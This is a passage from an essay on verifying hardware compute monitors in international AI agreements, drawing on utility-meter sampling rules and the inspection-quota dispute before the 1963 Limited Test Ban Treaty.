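Governments have long experience of accepting a measuring device and then checking that it stays accurate. Legal metrology is the set of rules for instruments such as the gas and electricity meters behind household bills. An official body examines the design, meters are tested before use, and officials recheck them in service. A similar scheme for compute monitors might look like this:

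| Check on a utility meter | Equivalent for a compute monitor | What it is best at finding |
|---|---|---|
| Type approval of the design | Bench tests, planted violations and a red team | Design errors |
| Initial verification of the meter | Tests of each unit before and after installation | Faulty parts and configuration errors |
| Periodic recheck | Repeated site tests and laboratory examination of a sample | Drift, wear and, if the laboratory looks for it, tampering |

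*Surveillance of utility meters in service on the basis of sampling inspections* (2017), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), explains how to recheck a large group of meters by testing a random sample. Every meter in the group must have the same chance of selection. The responsible authority chooses the sample or supervises the choice, and the parties agree on a way to prevent interference before the test. Nobody may repair or adjust the meters before they are tested. If the sample fails, the owner has to replace the whole group before its approval expires.

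The guide's example plan gives a group with 8% bad meters at most a 10% chance of passing. Testing 28 meters and allowing no failures would meet that standard, but it would be far too loose for the hidden training run. If each monitor covered ten GPUs, the slow run would require altering only 80 of the site's 10,000 monitors, or 0.8%. Keeping the chance of passing to at most 10% would then require testing 287 monitors and allowing no failures.

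The *In Service Testing (IST) Handbook* (2024), from Britain's Office for Product Safety & Standards, sets a sampling interval of three years for gas meters and six for electricity meters. The sample is 50 meters for a group of up to 3,200 and 200 for a group of more than 150,000. Energy suppliers obtain the meters themselves and may use some they have already disconnected, which saves money and avoids disturbing customers. An AI verifier couldn't let the prover choose the sample, because the prover would send in devices it hadn't altered.

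The intervals between tests would also have to be much shorter. Meter inspectors can wait years because they mainly look for gradual loss of accuracy, but a prover can alter a monitor the day after inspectors leave and finish the fast run within a month. Suppose the verifier removes 20 of the 10,000 monitors each month, without warning, and replaces them with tested spares. Each month's sample would have an 88% chance of including at least one of the 1,000 monitors the prover must alter for the fast run. For the slow run, the chance over a year would be 85%. These figures assume that the laboratory recognises every altered device and that the prover has no time to restore one before its removal.

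Self-tests can run much more often. A monitor can measure a known signal, check its memory for errors and confirm that its clock still agrees with other monitors' clocks. This helps find a dead sensor quickly, but someone who has altered the monitor can alter its self-test too. Comparing devices from outside gives better evidence. *A Contemplation on Electricity Meters In-Service Surveillance Assisted by Remote Error Monitoring* (Nakutis and Kaškonas, 2020) suggests that monitoring meters' errors remotely could help identify failing batches in time. A verifier could use similar results to decide which groups of devices to sample more heavily, while still choosing some devices at random.

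When a device is changed, the earlier evidence may no longer apply. Under British rules, a repaired meter stays in its original group if the repair leaves the official seal intact. A meter that needs a new seal joins a separate group, and changing an electronic part may require a new approval.

A firmware update deserves at least as much caution, since it can change every monitor at once. Before installing it, testers could play the same recorded traffic into the old and new versions and investigate any difference in the results. They would then need to repeat the planted-violation tests, at least for functions the update could affect. Repeating them all would take 590 trials, at 59 for each of ten kinds of violation. The parties could install the new version on a few devices first and compare them with the rest.

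An urgent security repair may not be able to wait for all of this. The parties could agree on a temporary approval with a fixed expiry date and extra inspections until then. Cankaya's design would reduce the number of updates because nobody could reprogram the taps. If the rules for judging the evidence changed, the parties would have to retest the system that applies them, but the taps could remain approved.

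### How many inspections would have been enough in 1963?

The parties must decide how much risk to accept, because none of these calculations can settle that. OIML calls the choice of sampling plan "a purely political decision", even for household meters. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over a much harder version of this decision when they tried to ban all nuclear tests.

Seismic stations could detect underground explosions but couldn't always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to inspect some of the sites of unexplained tremors. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) gives the standard American figure in the early 1960s as 20 inspections a year, enough to sample 20% of the unidentified events on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union usually offered three. The Kennedy administration came to think eight to ten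 were enough to deter cheating, and it reduced its demand to seven in February 1963, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five.

The American figures imply about 100 unidentified events a year. If inspectors had chosen among them at random, their chances would have been:

| Inspections a year | Chance of inspecting a single secret test | Chance of inspecting at least one of five |
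|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 14% |
| 7 | 7% | 31% |
| 20 | 20% | 68% |

Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious events. But no number of inspections in the table is obviously enough. Seven might deter a government that feared exposure, and 20 might not deter one that expected a large military gain. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that American officials disagreed about how many they needed. Better instruments didn't settle the matter either. In March 1963, The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued that progress in seismology had already made the American insistence on inspections look unwarranted.

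Inspections also risked exposing the inspected side's secrets. Khrushchev feared spying, and later wrote that inspectors would have discovered the Soviet Union's relative weakness. A prover with secret AI work may have the same objection to inspectors in its data centres.

In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, looked for a way to get more deterrence from the same number of inspections. About three quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in two remote areas, the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, where there was little for a spy to see. He suggested accepting three inspections a year anywhere in the Soviet Union and adding two that the Americans could use only in the Kuriles. He thought this would deter secret tests about as well as five inspections anywhere. He also proposed spreading the quotas over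 five years, with annual ceilings, so that the Americans could make up to seven inspections in one year. An AI verifier could bargain for a similar reserve of unannounced visits, so that the prover would be unsure when to expect them.

The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures, and Wiesner wasn't sure that the Soviet Union wanted a ban at all. In August 1963 they signed a treaty that prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It didn't cover underground tests, so it didn't require on-site inspections.

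Some American officials were willing to accept imperfect verification if it discouraged cheating, while conservative senators demanded an ironclad system. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, saw some risk in the administration's position on inspections but thought the risk without a treaty was greater. The treaty they got allowed underground testing, which, as Burr and Montford note, became routine. Both countries could carry out as many underground tests as they liked, rather than the few secret ones that inspectors might have missed under a full ban.
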